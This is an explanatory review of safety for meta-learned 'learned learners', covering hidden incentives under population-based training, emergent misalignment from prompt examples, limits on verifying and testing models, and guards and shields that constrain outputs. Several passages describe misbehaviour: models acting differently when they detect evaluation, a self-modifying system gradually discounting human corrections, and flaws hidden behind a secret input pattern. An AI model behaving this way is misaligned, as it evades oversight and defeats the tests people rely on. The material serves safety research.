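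The standard learners almost never failed either test without meta-learning, but they often failed with population-based training, especially when populations were large and intervals were short. Populations in the second test ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. The rewards and loss were the same as before, and the inner loop still used only the current reward.

One explanation is that the outer loop scores each learner on its reward at the end of an interval. By then a steady defector gets a reward of −0.5 per step and a steady cooperator gets 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. An experiment by Krueger and colleagues supports this. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over an interval, and agents did not learn to cooperate unless the interval was longer than one step.

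But population-based training caused failures even when $T$ was 1, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that this training method also exploits a correlation. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly gets a reward of −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating looks better than it is.

In a test with no outer loop, 30 agents were trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Ten learned to cooperate most of the time, and some were still doing so after 50,000 steps. This required a special starting point, including one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −0.5. Without this starting point, the agents always learned to defect. So meta-learning can reveal a hidden incentive, but an ordinary learner can occasionally find it too.

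The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward now, only the next learner in that copy benefits. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without meta-learning. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, no agent cooperated more than half the time with context swapping.

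The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked what it showed them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

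Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. They also call the simulation extremely crude. It was built so that users' tastes shift, so it can't be used to measure how much real recommenders change their users.

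These experiments show a risk that doesn't depend on mesa-optimization, so they don't support the argument about mesa-optimizers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy was a single adjustable number, the agent's tendency to defect, which is too simple to contain search or a mesa-objective. The outer loop selected numbers that scored well over time by a method the designers had meant to rule out. A developer who adds an outer loop only to tune learning rates could therefore change what a system does, and inspecting the loss function wouldn't reveal the change.

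### Narrow examples and broad lessons

A language model with fixed weights can also pick up unwanted behaviour from its prompt. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Afonin and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), claim that narrow examples in a prompt can also be enough to produce broadly misaligned behaviour.

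The binary example shows why a few examples can have such a wide effect. After the example $x = 0$, $y = 1$, both "flip the input" and "always 1" fit the data. But the learner refuses $x^* = 1$, the request it should refuse, only if it infers "flip the input". Just as the training tasks don't fully determine the learner, the examples in a prompt don't fully determine which rule it infers, so the choice between rules that fit depends on the learned learner's own inductive bias.

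Drawing a broad lesson from a narrow example can even be statistically correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the writers in a model's training data give bad advice on every subject, 0.5% give bad advice only about medicine, and the rest never do. After one piece of bad medical advice, the probability that the writer gives bad advice on everything is $1/1.5$, or about 67%. A model that predicts this writer well should therefore assign a high probability to bad advice about finance too. If the model's predictions are used as its own answers, predicting accurately can mean giving bad advice.

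Broad misbehaviour after narrow examples would be evidence that the learned learner generalises from its prompt in a way nobody wanted. It wouldn't by itself be evidence of a mesa-optimizer, because this explanation doesn't require a hidden objective. Clearing the prompt should remove the behaviour, since the weights haven't changed, but the same examples could bring it back.

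## Can anyone check that a given learned learner is safe?

A developer who can't rely on training to produce a safe learner could try to check the learner afterwards. Ideally, a program would take any learner and any safety constraint and always report correctly whether the learner meets the constraint. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no such program can exist if learners can be arbitrary programs. Real networks are finite, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but checking one can still take too long to be practical.

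### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether its function has the property. A property is non-trivial if some programs' functions have it and others' don't. A learning algorithm written as $g(D, x^*)$ is a function, so obeying the refusal rule is a property of this kind.

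The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a learner ever breaks the refusal rule. For any program $p$, we can build a learner that first runs $p$ and then, if $p$ stops, behaves like "repeat the label". If $p$ stops, this learner breaks the rule, but if $p$ runs forever, the learner never answers and so never breaks the rule. The checker could therefore determine whether $p$ stops, which no algorithm can do for every $p$. For example, $p$ could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The checker would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

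*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct intuition, using a hypothetical model that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the model's own code. The model misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the correct answer for every program. It still allows procedures that sometimes answer "don't know" or that work only for a restricted class of programs. It also allows proofs that a particular learner is safe. For example, a one-line proof shows that the learner "always output 0" obeys the refusal rule.

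Some safe programs have no proof of their safety. Suppose that every program that obeys the refusal rule had such a proof, in some proof system that never proves anything false. We could then search through all possible proofs while running the program on more and more inputs. We would always find either a proof or a violation eventually, which would tell us whether any given program obeys the rule. Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for every program. A developer can avoid this problem by designing the learner and its proof together.

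Rice's theorem also covers only properties of the function a program computes. A constraint on a network's objective is not such a property, so the theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can check that the constraint holds.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. They propose starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it.

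Their main example is halting. An ordinary feed-forward network always halts, because each layer takes a fixed number of steps. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, someone could run it on all $2^L$ of them and have a judge function approve or reject each output. Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might run forever, and so might an agent that calls the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps.

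However, halting alone doesn't make safety decidable. A program can take any whole number $n$, run $p$ for $n$ steps, and output 1 if $p$ has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input. But if 1 is the forbidden output, the program is safe only if $p$ never stops, so checking its safety would require solving the halting problem. The step counter makes safety decidable because it also limits how much input a system can read, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

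Halting is also unusually easy to preserve when components are combined. If two components each halt, running one after the other also halts. Harmlessness is harder to preserve, because two harmless subprograms can combine into a learner that reverses what it was taught. For most safety constraints, the hard part of the proposal is finding useful operations that preserve them. Melo and colleagues state that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, which is a weaker claim than the later title suggests.

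Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that their approach makes a property decidable for only one finite system at a time. Certifying a property for every possible finite system is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. For any machine, the proof constructs a logical statement that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the machine halts.

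A developer who wants to release one model of a known size doesn't need a guarantee for every size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced system does need one, because it might turn itself into any of these configurations. But a computer with $M$ bits of memory has only $2^M$ possible states, and its program is stored in that memory, so the program can't leave those states by rewriting itself unless it obtains more hardware. Checking them all is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, since one megabit of memory already gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states.

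### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns whether safety survives a system's next change to itself. An operator $\Phi$ takes a program $x$ and returns the modified program $\Phi(x)$. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to the set

$$\{x : x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}\}.$$

The conditions are that the function computed by $\Phi(x)$ depends only on the function computed by $x$, that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe when $\Phi$ is applied. Whether $\Phi(x)$ has the same safety status as $x$ is then a non-trivial property of the function computed by $x$, so Rice's theorem applies.

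Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after its next change. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all programs, including those whose current safety is unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change deletes every answer except the one for input 0. If we know that a program is safe now, we also know that it will be unsafe after this change.

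The inference holds for some other operators. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and the modification makes it run its original code on input 1 before giving that answer. The modified program is safe only if the original halts on input 1, and knowing the original's answer to input 0 doesn't help us find out whether it does. So some kinds of self-modification make the next step unpredictable, but the theorem doesn't show that all of them do.

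The paper concludes more broadly that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if its function has stopped changing. The binary example is a counterexample, because a system could cycle forever through the 16 learning algorithms that obey the refusal rule, changing at every step without ever breaking it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but does not consider a restricted system fully general. The claimed conflict between safety and generality therefore depends on defining generality as the freedom to make any modification.

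Another theorem in the paper states that no unconditional guarantee can come from a tower of supervisors, in which a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. But the theorem assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe. A supervisor could instead be a short, fixed program that checks proofs supplied by others. Finding the proofs might be extremely hard, but checking them wouldn't require a supervisor that modifies itself.

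In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) raise a more practical concern that doesn't depend on undecidability. They argue that behavioural tests certify a system's current policy but not the learner that will produce its later policies. They describe a system that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and whose changes to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections. If each change cut that weight by 10%, about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 changes, though the system might still perform its task well. They propose measuring how far a batch of corrections moves the learner. They support the idea with a small synthetic study but don't claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

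The difference between a policy and a learner also matters when the weights are fixed. The learner "repeat the label" obeys the refusal rule after an example labelled 0, because it then answers 0 to everything, but breaks the rule after an example labelled 1, because it then answers 1 to everything. A certificate for its current policy may therefore no longer hold after the next example. But a proof about the whole function $g(D, x^*)$ covers every dataset, so it remains valid whatever examples the learner sees, as long as the weights stay the same.

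### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, makes a broader case than Yao's earlier-discussed preprint on universal approximators. It presents five "pillars of impossibility", one of which is that verifying safety is computationally intractable. The proof starts from a logical formula with $m$ variables, each true or false. It constructs a policy that reads values for the variables and behaves unsafely exactly when they make the formula false. The policy is safe only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ combinations. Deciding whether a formula meets this condition is coNP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

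The proof is correct for a checker that must handle every policy. It doesn't show that a particular trained policy is hard to check, just as "A or not A" is easy to check even though other formulas are difficult.

Yao claims that the result also covers realistic safety standards, such as an error rate of one in a billion. But the proof works only for tolerances below $2^{-m}$, the error rate of a policy that fails on only one input. A tolerance of one in a billion is below this limit only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million of those. For longer inputs, where the proof doesn't apply to that tolerance, random sampling can distinguish, with high confidence, a policy that never fails from one whose error rate exceeds one in a billion.

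Yao's argument also relies on the claim that robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, then argues that an arbitrarily small change can push the margin below the required level. Continuity implies the opposite. If the requirement is 0.1 and a network's margin is 0.2, all sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 0.1, so the safe networks around it take up some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold. If such policies had measure zero, the simulation should have found none.

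Yao also argues that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy remains unsafe under all of them. A technique that replaces every policy with "always output 0" is a counterexample under the refusal rule. This would make every policy useless, but the theorem doesn't require techniques to preserve usefulness.

*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the coNP result and several others as evidence against a general procedure for certifying alignment. Großmann doubts that alignment is solvable in general, but stresses that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

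### Checking a finite network

For a finite network with inputs of fixed length, an inspector could in principle test every possible input. Suppose a learner sees ten examples, each with a ten-bit input and a one-bit label, followed by a ten-bit query. Its full input is $10 \times 11 + 10 = 120$ bits long, so there are $2^{120}$ possible inputs (about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$). At a billion billion inputs per second, testing them all would take about 42 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Melo and colleagues suggest $2^{80}$ inputs as a tractable limit, which would take two weeks at the same speed.

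A proof can cover many cases without running any of them. Suppose the learner multiplies each of its 120 input bits by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If a certain bit of the query is 1, the learner must refuse by answering 0. The highest total it can reach in those cases is the sum of the constant, that bit's weight, and all the positive weights among the other 119, which takes about 120 additions to compute. If this sum is not positive, the learner refuses in all $2^{119}$ cases.

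Hidden layers make such calculations less precise. For example, if two hidden units always have equal outputs between 0 and 1, and an output unit subtracts one from the other, the final output is always 0. But a method that tracks only the range of each unit would give a range of −1 to 1 for that output, so it couldn't confirm that the network is safe if the constraint forbids outputs above 0.5.

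The method is sound, because it never approves an unsafe network, but incomplete, because it fails to approve some safe ones. The impossibility and hardness results above concern procedures that must give a correct verdict in every case, so they don't rule out incomplete methods. A developer could reject every network the method doesn't approve, or train networks to be easy for it to verify. However, some good learners would be rejected, and the method might approve too few useful ones.

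Exact verification is hard even for simple networks. Großmann cites a 2017 result that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that tools for verifying feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the past decade, but that transformers remain largely out of their reach. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also reports that little work has been done on verifying transformers.

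### Verifying transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a given transformer encoder output 1. Most verification tasks include this question. If an output of 1 means that the encoder has broken a rule, answering the question determines whether it always obeys the rule. An encoder reads a whole input and produces one answer without writing intermediate tokens.

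The answer depends on the length of the inputs and the precision of the arithmetic. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a different simplified model, in which each attention head looks at exactly one token. Together, the results are:

| Transformers to check | Length of input | Can one algorithm check them all? | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive encoders with unlimited precision | Unlimited | No | Undecidable |
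| The same encoders, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | No | Undecidable |
| The same encoders | At most $n$ | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoders with a fixed number of bits per value | Unlimited | Yes | At least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |
| Transformers whose heads each look at one token | Unlimited | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is the version of NP that allows exponential time to check a proposed solution. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, their problem takes doubly exponential time under standard assumptions, on the order of $2^{2^s}$ steps for a transformer of size $s$.

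When inputs have a maximum length $n$, the difficulty of checking depends on how the problem states $n$. If $n$ adds its full value to the problem's size, so that a limit of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000, checking is NP-complete. If $n$ is written in ordinary digits, one extra digit makes the longest input ten times as long, and checking is NEXPTIME-complete.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved their result by building small transformers that count to enormous numbers. The size of these transformers grows only polynomially with a number $k$, but the shortest input they accept has at least $2^{2^k}$ symbols. For $k = 7$, that is more than $10^{38}$ symbols. If accepting an input meant breaking a rule, such a transformer would obey the rule on every shorter input.

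No real context window is anywhere near that long, so these extreme examples matter little for deployed models. Those models fall in the third row of the table, where checking is still NP-complete at best. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how far their analysis extends to fixed-precision models with softmax attention, which are closer to what developers use. They suggest looking for classes of transformer that can't build such large counters and may be easier to verify.

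They also proved that deciding whether two of their transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. So an inspector can't, in general, avoid the difficulty by comparing a new learner with one known to be safe. Like Rice's theorem, these results don't rule out verifying a particular transformer.

### What testing leaves open

Most safety checks today run a model on a sample of cases and prove nothing about the rest. In the binary example, suppose a tester has checked seven of the eight cases and every answer obeys the refusal rule. Two of the 256 learning algorithms fit these results, because the answer in the eighth case could be 0 or 1. If $x^* = 1$ in that case, one of the two obeys the rule and the other breaks it. If $x^* = 0$, both obey it, because the tester has already checked all four cases the rule applies to.

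With 120 input bits, there are far too many relevant cases to test. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe policy passes them all by misbehaving only on an untested input.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to a test set that grows while the system changes. After $t$ changes, the tester checks inputs 0 to $t$, and the system answers these correctly and all later ones wrongly, so it passes every round of tests but is never safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident.

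The same paper claims that any checker that finishes in finite time must have this blind spot, because it can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour. That is true of a checker that sees only outputs, but one that reads the code or weights can draw conclusions about inputs it never runs, as in the calculation with 120 additions.

Passing a test can be good evidence that a learned learner is safe, though not proof. If training usually produces learners that treat similar cases in similar ways, a learner that answers well on tested cases is more likely to answer well on similar untested ones. The strength of this evidence depends on the inductive bias of training as well as the number of tests.

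### Statistical guarantees

Random sampling gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the learner works. If a learner fails on a fraction $q$ of cases, the probability that it passes $n$ independent random tests is

$$(1 - q)^n \leq e^{-qn}.$$

When $qn = 3$, this is at most about 5%. So if a learner passes all $n$ tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 passed tests, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes 3 billion. Even one failure in a billion may be too many for a system that acts very often. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second with that failure rate would fail about once every 11.6 days.

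The guarantee holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a 120-bit learner misbehaves only when 40 particular bits match a secret pattern. Each uniformly random test has about a one in a trillion chance of matching it, so 3 billion tests would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the flaw. The limit of one failure in a billion would still be correct for random inputs, but someone who knows the pattern could make the learner fail every time. According to cryptographic results, there can even be flaws that no efficient test can find.

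The distribution can change even without an attacker. Tests on inputs between −1 and 1 would never reveal that the earlier recurrent learner with $r = 0.5$ diverges when $x = 3$. A meta-learner is especially prone to this problem because people use it to learn new tasks. Testers must sample tasks and datasets as well as queries, because a thousand queries on one task reveal little about how the learner handles others.

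A model may also behave differently during tests than in use. Großmann cites an experiment in which language models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on texts describing evaluation procedures. If a model responds to signs that it is being tested, a low failure rate on the benchmark doesn't imply a low rate in ordinary use, even when the prompts ask for the same things.

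## Can a constraint be guaranteed whatever the learner has learned?

A developer who can't check a learned learner can still control its outputs with a guard, a fixed mechanism outside the learner that checks each proposed output and replaces any that fail. If a constraint can be checked on each output separately, a guard can enforce it whatever the learner's weights are.

In the binary example, a guard for the refusal rule outputs 0 whenever $x^*$ is 1, and otherwise passes on the learner's answer. It turns each of the 256 learning algorithms into one of the 16 that obey the rule, and leaves those 16 unchanged. "Repeat the label" becomes a learner that repeats the label when $x^*$ is 0 and refuses when $x^*$ is 1. The guard therefore removes every unsafe learner and keeps every safe one, which limits on size or memory rarely do. Nobody needs to know which of the 256 the guard is applied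 to, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this guarantee.

### Projecting outputs onto an allowed set

The same idea works for numerical outputs. Suppose the allowed outputs form a set $C$ that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes the straight line between any two of its points). The guard replaces each proposal $z$ with the nearest point in $C$, called the projection of $z$ onto $C$ and written $P(z)$. The guard leaves a proposal unchanged if it is already in $C$.

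Every output is then allowed by construction. Projection also doesn't increase the error against an allowed target, which is a standard result. Suppose the allowed range is 0 to 1, the target is 0.9 and the learner proposes 1.1. The guard outputs 1.0, and the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

The general proof takes two steps. For any allowed target $t$,

$$(z - P(z)) \cdot (t - P(z)) \leq 0.$$

If this product were positive, moving a little way from $P(z)$ towards $t$ would bring us closer to $z$. Convexity means that the points on the way are allowed, so $P(z)$ wouldn't be the nearest allowed point after all. Expanding the squared distance then gives

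$$\|z - t\|^2 = \|z - P(z)\|^2 + \|P(z) - t\|^2 - 2\,(z - P(z)) \cdot (t - P(z)) \geq \|P(z) - t\|^2.$$

A universal meta-learner with the guard attached can still approximate every learning algorithm whose outputs are always allowed. If $g(D, x^*)$ is such an algorithm, the meta-learner can come within $\varepsilon$ of it on a bounded region, and adding the guard keeps it within $\varepsilon$ because projection can't increase the error. The approximation holds only on the bounded region, but the guard prevents forbidden outputs for every input, including those that meta-training never produced. The set $C$ can also depend on the test input, as it does in the refusal rule.

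Projection reduces accuracy when the correct answer is forbidden. If the target were 1.1, the guard would introduce an error of 0.1 into a perfect proposal.

If the allowed set isn't convex, every output is still allowed, but the error can grow. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle on one side or the other, so the allowed positions run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. If the target is 0.6 and the proposal is 0.45, the output becomes 0.4, the nearest allowed position, and the error rises from 0.15 to 0.2. The error can at most double, because the target is itself allowed, so the nearest allowed point is no farther from the proposal than the target is.

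A guard can also interfere with training. Once it has clipped 1.1 to 1.0, a small change in the learner's weights doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the learner gets no signal to correct itself. A simple remedy is to compute the training loss on the raw proposal and project only the outputs the system acts on.

Engineers already use projection in control systems. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (Sambharya and Stellato, 2024) cites neural-network controllers whose last layer projects the solution onto the set of feasible solutions.

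### Guards for learned optimizers

A learned optimizer is a meta-learner that has trained on many optimisation problems and proposes the steps for solving a new one. It is often much faster than a classical method on familiar problems, but it may diverge on unfamiliar ones. Convergence is a property of the whole sequence of steps, so projecting each output onto a fixed set can't guarantee it. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) guarantees convergence by checking every step.

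Their method, Safeguarded L2O (for "learning to optimize"), needs a classical algorithm as a fallback. Let $T(x)$ be the point that the classical algorithm would move to from $x$, for example by a gradient step. At a solution the classical algorithm stays where it is, so the distance $\|x - T(x)\|$, called the residual, is zero there. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The learned optimizer proposes a point $y$.
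2. The guard computes the residual $\|y - T(y)\|$ and compares it with $\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ is a threshold based on earlier residuals and $\alpha$ is a constant below 1.
3. If the residual is small enough, the system moves to $y$. Otherwise it discards $y$ and moves from its current point $x$ to $T(x)$.
4. The guard updates $\mu$.

We can put this guard around the runaway learner, which estimated a slope from the repeated example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and moved away from the true slope at every step. Let the fallback be gradient descent with step size 0.5, so that the residual at an estimate $h$ is half its distance from 2. Let $\alpha$ be 0.9, and let $\mu$ be the latest residual that met the test, which is one of five update rules that Heaton and colleagues offer:

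| Current estimate | Learner's proposal | Residual of the proposal | Largest residual accepted | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 1.75 |

The guard rejects every proposal, so the estimate approaches 2 exactly as it would under gradient descent. A learner that moved 90% of the way to the answer at each step would first propose 1.8. The guard would accept this proposal because its residual is only 0.1, and the system would beat the fallback.

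The guard also catches the learner that converged for inputs between −1 and 1 but diverged on the example $x = 3$, $y = 6$. A suitable step size for this example is 1/9, which takes gradient descent from 0 to the true slope of 2 in one step. The learner proposes a slope of 9, whose residual of 7 exceeds the guard's limit of 1.8.

The convergence theorem puts no condition on what the learned optimizer proposes. It does require that the problem have a solution and that the fallback leave solutions, and only solutions, unchanged. The fallback must also be "averaged", meaning that each of its steps is a weighted average of staying put and applying a map that never increases the distance between two points. The theorem also assumes that the fallback's residual grows without limit far from the origin, though a weaker condition is enough. If the guard accepts infinitely many proposals, the thresholds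 must shrink to zero, which all five update rules ensure. Under these conditions, the distance between the system's current point and the set of solutions tends to zero.

If the guard never stops accepting proposals, the shrinking thresholds force their residuals towards zero. If it does stop, only the classical algorithm runs from then on, and that algorithm converges from any starting point.

Heaton and colleagues let the threshold lag behind the current residual because the best learned optimizers sometimes do worse for a few steps before doing much better. A guard that required progress at every step would lose this advantage.

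In one experiment, the learned optimizer had to recover a list of 500 numbers, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. About 10% of the numbers were nonzero in the training lists, compared with about 20% in the test lists, which also had larger values. The optimizer diverged without the guard but converged with it, and the guard used the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. In another experiment, the learned optimizer was trained to remove one kind of noise from images and then tested on a different kind. The guard used the fallback intermittently, and the method again converged.

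The theorem covers convex problems and describes behavior only in the limit. Sambharya and Stellato point out that safeguarding gives no tight guarantee for a fixed number of steps, which matters for a controller that has time for only 20. They instead derive bounds on performance after a given number of steps, which hold with high probability for problems from a known distribution.

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) replaces the residual test with a direct comparison. The learned optimizer and gradient descent each propose a point, and the guard keeps the one with the lower loss. From a slope estimate of 0 in the example above, the runaway learner proposes −1, with a loss of 4.5, and gradient descent proposes 1, with a loss of 0.5. Gradient descent cuts the loss to a quarter at every step in this example, so the guarded system cuts it by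 at least that much, whatever the learner proposes.

This guard has fewer settings, and it takes less computation because it doesn't need another gradient after the learned optimizer makes its proposal. Vítků and colleagues proved that it converges for losses that are smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere). Their experiments used the learned optimizer to train neural networks, whose losses are not convex, so the main theorem doesn't cover them.

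In those experiments, the learned optimizer beat gradient descent at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps, even on the dataset it was meta-trained on. The guarded version kept the early speed and then switched to gradient descent. The older guard also prevented divergence, but it lost much of the early speed.

Computing the loss on a whole dataset at every step would be too slow, so the guard estimated it from ten small batches. On one unfamiliar dataset, the guarded optimizer started to diverge after 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspect that the loss was by then so low that noise in the estimate exceeded the difference between the two proposals, causing the guard to keep choosing the wrong one. The theorem assumes that the guard compares the true losses, so its guarantee did not apply here.

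### Shields and the possibility of stopping later

In reinforcement learning, a guard that overrides an agent's actions is called a shield. An action can be harmless when taken but leave the agent no safe action later. For example, if a train is moving at 20 metres per second and is 30 metres from the point where it must stop, it can accelerate for another second without passing that point, but no brakes could then stop it in time.

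Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train to explain how a shield can avoid this. Let the train be at position $x$ with speed $v$, and let $e$ be the point where it must stop. It can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and it chooses again at most $T$ seconds later. The shield allows acceleration only if

$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \leq e.$$

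The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for $T$ seconds and then braked. With $A = B = 1$, $T = 1$ and a speed of 20 metres per second, the train would cover 20.5 metres while accelerating and 220.5 metres while braking. The shield therefore blocks acceleration and brakes instead when fewer than 241 metres remain.

The proof of safety uses an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that the train can still stop in time, or $x + v^2/2B \leq e$. A human expert proves that the invariant implies safety, that every action the shield allows preserves it, and that at least one allowed action always exists. If the train starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, it stays safe for as long as it runs. These proofs depend only on the shield and a model of the train, so nobody has to verify the agent's network.

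A shield with a fixed model must allow for the worst case of anything unknown, which can make the agent far too cautious. In the adaptive version, the train's real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$ when the agent commands $u$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown in advance. The shield keeps bounds on both and tightens them as it collects noisy measurements. If the bounds guarantee braking at only 0.5 metres per second squared, a train at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it needs 250 metres. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

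Since the measurements are noisy, each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The shield starts with a safety budget $\varepsilon$ and deducts the chance of error whenever it updates a bound. A budget of one in a million, for example, allows 100 updates with a one in 100 million chance of error each. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds and keeps using the ones it has.

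The agent can influence how the shield uses the budget and weights the measurements, but only before the agent knows their values. Otherwise it could measure the same quantity many times and keep the most favourable reading. For a similar reason, the shield never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

The main theorem states that every state the system passes through is safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whatever the agent does. It holds only in what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, where the real system behaves as the model allows for some value of the unknowns, the measurement noise has the assumed distribution, and the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant with correct bounds.

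This suits meta-learning because the same shield can protect an agent as it trains in many environments with different values of $\theta$ and $\varphi$. The shield resets its bounds and receives a new budget at the start of each episode, so the guarantee applies to each episode separately. With a budget of one in a million, a million episodes could produce one expected failure.

### Constraints that hold on average

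*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't need a hand-written model of the environment. The agent trains in a simulator, where it is allowed to break the constraint, and then has to learn a new task in the real world without breaking it.

Training produces a collection of policies, each nearly optimal for one representative task, and a single safe policy that satisfies the constraint on all of them. On the new task, the agent begins with the safe policy alone. It then picks the most promising candidate from the collection and, at the start of each episode, runs that candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise. If the measured rewards and costs don't match those predicted for the candidate during training, the agent discards it and tries another. If they match, $\alpha$ rises in stages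 until the agent runs the candidate almost all the time.

The constraint in this work is on an average. A policy's safety score, which is the expected sum of its discounted costs and credits over an episode, must be at least 0. Suppose the safe policy scores 1 and the worst possible score is −10. Ignoring small error terms, the algorithm's first nonzero $\alpha$ is then $1/21$. Even if the candidate is as bad as possible, the mixture scores $\tfrac{20}{21} \cdot 1 - \tfrac{1}{21} \cdot 10 \approx 0.48$, so it satisfies the constraint. But in about one episode in 21, the agent runs the bad candidate from start to finish.

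A limit on the average is reasonable for machine wear or the time a robot spends in a restricted area, but it is much less suitable for harms that must never happen. Ni and Kamgarpour nevertheless name collision avoidance among their motivating applications.

They prove that with high probability every mixture the agent uses on the new task satisfies the constraint, and that the agent's performance approaches the optimum. This guarantee requires that the new task come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that a single policy exist that satisfies the constraint on every possible task with some margin $\xi$. A smaller margin makes learning slower, and halving it at least quadruples the bound on the real-world experience needed. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

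In a small experiment, an agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in noise level, which is how often the agent's moves went astray. A safe policy was easy to find, because any policy that is safe at the highest noise level is also safe at lower ones. On ten test tasks, the agent stayed within the constraint and lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three rival methods. Ni and Kamgarpour leave to future work tasks from outside the training distribution, where a learned learner is most likely to behave in ways its developers don't expect.

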